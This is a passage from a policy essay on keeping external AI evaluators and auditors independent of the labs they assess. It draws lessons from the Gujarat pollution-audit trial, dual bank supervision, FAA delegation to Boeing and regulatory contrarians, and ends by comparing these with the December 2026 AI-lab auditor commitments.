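Bak-Coleman points out that Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and is among those METR credits for its report on risks at four companies, including OpenAI. The checklist that accompanied the report did not show his recent job at OpenAI. In another of Bak-Coleman's examples, METR assessed Anthropic while one of the evaluators was talking to Anthropic about a job, and the answer to the question about simultaneous employment was still "No".

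The job talks are a more serious conflict than the old job, because a pending offer gives the evaluator a material reason to be lenient during the evaluation. But Bak-Coleman learned of them from METR's own disclosures, so METR had apparently revealed more than the checklist required. METR's conflict policy is based on how a tie would look to a reasonable outsider. That test is broader than AEF-1's question and seems to cover a recent job or a pending offer.

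The Forum's defenders could also fairly argue that AEF-1's general duty to disclose conflicts already covers such cases, and people involved in the project had directed Bak-Coleman to AEF-1 after his first article. The Forum does not seem to have published an answer to his second article yet, but that appeared only on 3 December 2026. A general duty still leaves each evaluator to judge her own case, and auditors who merely imagined that a company had hired them judged its accounts more favourably. Asking evaluators three more questions, about jobs in the past four years, consulting and current job talks, would lose almost no expertise because the questions exclude nobody.

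Disclosure lets readers discount a report, but it does not make the evaluator any stricter, and readers can't easily tell how much to discount. Recusal seems the better rule for an evaluator with a pending job offer, since it affects few people for a short time. Disclosure may be enough for someone who left a lab three years ago.

AEF-1 also has a gap because, as Bak-Coleman notes, it bars the developer of a system from controlling the assessor but does not bar the developer's competitors from doing so. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire, an interpretability company, as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not rule out the appointment. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

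Government bodies could borrow from these documents, but they have not agreed on a standard for outside evaluators. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on an EU AI Office workshop about these evaluators' qualifications and independence.

The rules will matter more as evaluators move into the labs. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that frontier AI companies have committed to giving outsiders access like that of employees. In its letter, the Forum asks that evaluators be able to use the same systems and physical spaces as senior staff and have candid one-to-one conversations with those staff. Such access would make evaluators less dependent on what a lab chooses to send them. Like resident inspectors, they would also be in daily contact with people they may like and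 admire. The letter doesn't limit how long an evaluator may stay in one lab.

A limit on how long evaluators stay in a posting may be worth setting even while they are still seeking access. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access the company's chief executive had promised. The NRC set its first limit within two years of sending its first residents to the plants, before any of them had been there long enough to reach it.

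## Safeguards that change how decisions are made: second reviews, appointed critics and who pays the auditor

Staff rules are meant to keep officials' judgement independent. An agency can also accept that its staff may see things as the industry does, and have somebody else check their work. The strongest evidence for such checks comes from a randomised trial of pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

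### Auditors the factories could not choose

Since 1996, plants in Gujarat that could pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollution in the plant's air and water, and reports to the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although the work at a textile plant should have cost about 40,000. Some auditors evidently weren't taking all the samples.

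Gujarat already had safeguards on paper. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports.

The trial ran for two years and covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. A lottery put about half of them under a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
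- A common pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges repeated 20 percent of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

The colleges also visited some plants under the old system, so the researchers could see how honest ordinary audits were. For soot and dust, auditors reported that 7 percent of readings were above the legal limit, while the colleges found that 59 percent were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, compared with 19 percent of the colleges' readings.

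Across all pollutants, about 29 of every 100 readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new system cut that to about 5. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the reform worked without replacing the auditors.

Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, though a few very dirty plants account for part of that figure. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator used its powers. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in less than 10 percent of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70 percent of cases where a plant was over ten times the limit. Honest reports changed plants' behaviour where the regulator was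 likely to act on them, so accurate reports alone should achieve less for the British and American AI evaluators, which lack such powers.

The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show which mattered most. The accuracy bonus and the colleges' checks may both have helped, since reported pollution jumped when the bonus began, and auditors whose work the colleges had recently checked became more accurate even at plants under the old system. Higher pay alone would probably have done little, because an auditor could have kept the extra money and still invented the readings.

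This is strong evidence about material capture. Gujarat's auditors skewed their reports because they wanted plants to hire them again, and they spent only about three days a year at each plant, which left little time to form friendships. Paying an evaluator from a common pool won't change her mind if she sincerely thinks a lab's danger threshold is sensible. The unannounced second reading is the part most likely to help when an evaluator shares the lab's outlook, provided that the second reader doesn't share it too.

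The researchers estimated costs of about $1,300 per plant and benefits of about $7,300, and they call both figures tentative. They warn that the effect might shrink over time, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

### The same bank under two supervisors

Many American banks answer to both a state supervisor and a federal one, which makes it possible to test second reviews among public officials. Comparing the banks that each supervises would be misleading, because banks choose their regulators. If risky banks prefer the gentler supervisor, that supervisor will give many bad ratings and look strict.

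*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) avoids this problem by using a 1994 law under which state and federal supervisors take turns examining the same bank, usually every 12 or 18 months. The schedule is fixed in advance, so a bank shouldn't be systematically in worse condition when the federal examiners arrive. Suppose a bank gets a rating of 1 (the best) from the state, then 2 from the federal examiners, then 1 and 2 again. A real decline in the bank would not reverse each time the examiner changed, so the difference must come from the examiners.

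Federal examiners were much tougher. Between 1996 and 2010 they made 62 percent of the downgrades and only 45 percent of the upgrades. The gap was widest in ratings of bank management, where examiners have the most room for judgement.

The federal examiners seem to have had good reasons for being tougher. States whose supervisors were more lenient than their federal counterparts had more bank failures, and a wide gap between the two at a particular bank predicted later trouble there. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the states' leniency to concern for the local economy and a shortage of money and skilled staff, and found no support for the revolving door as an explanation. They did not measure whether state examiners identified with bankers, so cultural capture remains possible, but a state official worried about local jobs could be lenient without it.

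Alternating between state and federal examiners had two weaknesses as a safeguard. State examiners partly reversed the federal downgrades when their turn came, and banks seem to have tidied up their accounts before federal examinations. Before the new schedule, both supervisors had monitored each bank in every period, and the researchers found that alternating was more lenient than having the tougher examiner there every time. The schedule spared banks the burden of two examinations, as Congress had wanted, but a second reviewer who replaces the first every other year is a much weaker check than one who reviews the same case.

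### What a second reviewer adds

A second reviewer helps most when she makes different mistakes from the first. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) applies this idea to AI systems that audit other AI systems, since two systems built on the same model may have the same blind spots. It applies just as well to people. If reviewer A misses a hazard with probability a, and reviewer B with probability b, the chance that both miss it is

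a·b + ρ·√(a(1 − a)·b(1 − b)),

where ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. It is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if two equally skilled reviewers always miss the same things.

| Second reviewer | A misses | B misses | ρ | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | – | – | 20% |
| Equally skilled, same blind spots | 20% | 20% | 1 | 20% |
| Equally skilled, some shared blind spots | 20% | 20% | 0.5 | 12% |
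| Equally skilled, unrelated mistakes | 20% | 20% | 0 | 4% |
| Half as careful, unrelated mistakes | 20% | 40% | 0 | 8% |

In this example, a less skilled outsider is a better second reviewer than a skilled colleague who shares many of the first reviewer's blind spots. If most people who can test frontier models learned how at a few labs, their mistakes could be highly correlated, though nobody knows how strong the correlation is.

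The Federal Reserve changed its supervision of the biggest banks partly along these lines. In 2010 it set up the Large Institution Supervision Coordinating Committee, whose members come from Washington and several regional Fed banks. The committee directs "horizontal" reviews, which examine the same issue at several banks at once. An examiner in New York who has grown used to one bank's habits now has to defend her view to colleagues who have seen how other banks handle the same issue. In the yearly stress tests, the Fed estimates a bank's possible losses with its own models, so it depends less on the bank's own assessment.

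Comparing banks can't reveal a mistake they all make. Before 2008, a horizontal review would have found value-at-risk models at every large bank, and reviewers might have been reassured that the models were so widely used. A central committee also passes on its leaders' preferences, including any preference for lighter supervision. The big banks' higher capital since the crisis is weak evidence that the committee works, because new rules required much of the increase.

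### Taking back some of the work

After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress changed how the FAA delegates work to manufacturers. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 requires the FAA to approve each company employee who will act on its behalf and to give those employees advisers from the FAA's staff. Manufacturers must disclose more about safety-critical systems, and their managers can be fined for interfering with the approved employees.

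The law also created a panel of experts to see whether such arrangements were working. In February 2024 the panel reported that Boeing had reorganised the unit in a way that made interference harder, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and layoffs. The reform had given the FAA more control over these employees but left them on Boeing's payroll, whereas auditors in the Gujarat trial were no longer paid by the firms they audited.

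The FAA had separately stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX. In September 2025 it returned part of that job, and the FAA and Boeing began issuing certificates in alternate weeks. This resembles the arrangement for state banks. If the FAA published the faults each side found, and Boeing couldn't choose which planes came up in which week, researchers could estimate how lenient Boeing's inspectors are.

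An agency that approved a design also has a reason not to find fault with the approval after a crash. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board, fully independent since 1975, investigates crashes instead. It makes no aviation rules, so it has none of its own to defend.

But the Board can only make recommendations, and the FAA can ignore them. After a fire in an airliner's cargo hold in 1988, the Board recommended smoke detectors and fire extinguishing systems for holds of that type. The FAA decided that the cost was too high. In 1996 a fire in the same type of hold brought down ValuJet Flight 592 and killed all 110 people on board, and two years later the FAA ordered the equipment. The Board also relies on manufacturers and airlines to help with its investigations, because they know the equipment best, so it too depends on industry for information.

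### Outsiders in the room

Ayres and Braithwaite proposed a more ambitious check called tripartism. A public interest group would see everything the regulator sees, take part in its negotiations with the firm, and have the same right to take the firm to court. A firm that had won over its inspector would have to win over the group as well. Since it might manage that too, they wanted other groups to be able to compete for the role.

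Trade unions play a similar role in workplace safety. David Weil reported in 1991 that American inspectors visited unionised workplaces more often, examined them more thoroughly and imposed larger penalties. This fits the theory, but unionised workplaces differ from others in many ways, and stricter inspection does not prove that fewer workers were injured.

As a milder safeguard, the association through which state insurance commissioners draft model laws pays the expenses of consumer representatives who attend its meetings. The law professor Daniel Schwarcz examined this and similar programmes in a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's 2014 book and concluded that they can make regulation more protective of consumers. His evidence is suggestive at best, because it consists of case studies and he had been one of the representatives himself. The association also helps to choose the representatives,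 so it can favour agreeable critics.

Such a scheme is useful only if outsiders know something that the regulator would not otherwise hear. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked at this question by counting the sources cited in each of 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles.

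No type of commenter reliably cited its own work more than the others did, although the researchers had expected businesses to, as earlier researchers had found in public health. Over half of all the self-citations came from 38 of the 779 commenters they compared, including 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses and 9 universities.

Tran and colleagues find little sign that companies use comments alone for information capture. That conclusion seems fair, though a count of citations can't show what officials read or believed. A company's most valuable information may also be unpublished test results that it has no reason to cite, and companies can speak to officials in private. Still, the finding counts against the claim that only the labs have evidence to offer.

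Officials can consult outsiders and still disregard them. The same paper describes Love's study of 854 federal rules, in which agencies made no related change to the binding text about two-thirds of the times they cited a comment. Love thinks agencies cite comments partly to protect their rules in court.

### Paid to disagree

Brett McDonnell and Schwarcz proposed "regulatory contrarians" in 2011. A contrarian works in or alongside an agency, with some independence from its leaders, and studies and criticises its work but can't overrule anyone. The US National Taxpayer Advocate fits the description. She works inside the Internal Revenue Service, and the law requires her to report to Congress every year without letting the agency's leaders review the report first.

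A contrarian can point out an assumption that everyone else in the office takes for granted, and that a reviewer would miss if they only checked the work against it. But a contrarian can only persuade, and Raghuram Rajan's reception at the Fed's 2005 conference shows how little an eminent critic may achieve when the group doesn't want to listen.

It probably matters who is appointed as the critic. In an experiment that Charlan Nemeth and colleagues published in 2001, groups came up with better ideas when one member really disagreed than when a member played devil's advocate. An agency may therefore gain little from asking a loyal employee to argue the other side for an afternoon. A regulator's leaders also usually appoint the critic, so they can choose someone unlikely to challenge them.

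Many agencies already employ people who disagree, and a formal dissent procedure gives them a way to be heard. At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an employee can file a "differing professional opinion". A panel reviews it, and the panel includes someone from a list the employee suggests. A senior manager then decides, and the employee can appeal.

Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used the procedure in 2013. He argued that new findings about nearby earthquake faults meant the plant no longer met the terms of its licence. The panel disagreed, and in 2014 the agency rejected his view. He may have been wrong, but the procedure made the agency answer him in writing. However, the people who decided worked for the agency he was criticising.

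Carmen Segarra had no such protection when she disagreed with her superiors at the New York Fed. A dissent procedure costs little and leaves a record that an inquiry can later use. But it can help only if some staff haven't adopted the industry's view and still see the problem, as the FAA's engineers did. Even they may not use it if they fear for their careers. I know of no study that compares the decisions of agencies with and without contrarians or dissent procedures.

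### Auditors for the AI labs

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as self-regulation. In December the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the year, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post. They also "aim" to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by the end of January.

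Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The published dates and commitments leave out most of what made the audits in the Gujarat trial honest.

| | Gujarat trial | December 2026 commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | A lottery | The company |
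| Who pays | A common pool, at a fixed rate | No rule; the company hires the auditor |
| Who checks the auditor | Colleges repeat 20% of readings | Not mentioned |
| Reward for accuracy | A bonus in the second year | Not mentioned |
| What follows a bad result | The regulator can close the plant | Not mentioned |

AI labs choose and pay their own auditors, as industrial plants in Gujarat did before the trial, but with fewer legal requirements. That doesn't mean AI auditors will invent results. They have only six possible clients, all of them famous, and an auditor who missed something terrible might never work again. But auditors also know that a lab can prefer one who is easy to please.

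Some auditors themselves want tighter rules. *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), published by Federal News Network, argues that a credible market would protect auditors who do the work properly from rivals who undercut them. Avani Desai, who runs an audit firm, asks who will audit the AI auditors and calls the gap in the accord a "giant loophole" (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Both writers work for firms that could gain from such rules, but the prices in Gujarat support their point, since an honest auditor could hardly compete with one who skipped the samples.

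Nonprofit evaluators face a similar pressure even when a lab pays them nothing. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard for independence, can't stop a lab from using future access to influence them. An evaluator may soften a report because she wants the lab to invite her back. Random assignment would address this, because the lab would no longer choose its next evaluator.

A common pool would need somebody to run it. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes talks among Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about an industry body that would test advanced models before release. It would be patterned on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. Such a body could collect fees from every lab and assign the auditors, so no auditor would depend on pleasing one client. But if the labs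 controlled it, auditors would still have a reason to please the labs as a group. The Gujarat trial did not test a pool run by the industry, because the researchers raised the money and drew the lots themselves.

There is also a shortage of potential auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that an auditor's pay never depend on the audit's result, but notes that many experts own shares in frontier AI companies. Excluding them all could leave too few auditors, and including them without safeguards would create obvious conflicts of interest. A second review by other people would help, because it checks an auditor's work even if she has ties to the industry.

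An AI audit is harder to double-check than a factory audit, where a college could measure the same pollutants at the same chimney with the same equipment. Another team can rerun an AI auditor's tests and confirm the scores if the lab keeps that version of the model available, but it is harder to check whether those were the right tests. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. An agency could have the second team choose its own tests for a random fifth of the audits, which would check the first team's choice of tests as well as its scores.

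None of the December deadlines requires a company to publish its auditor's findings. Some good evidence for publication comes from workplace safety. The economist Matthew Johnson studied the US safety regulator's press releases about firms it had fined. He estimated in 2020 that a single release improved compliance at nearby workplaces as much as 210 extra inspections would have. He measured how publicity affects firms, not how it affects the people who inspect them.

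Publishing an evaluator's report lets outsiders see which tests she ran and argue with her conclusions. The US centre gave up this scrutiny when it stopped publishing its reports. Where a full report would help attackers, an agency could still give it to a second team with security clearance and publish whether the two teams agreed.
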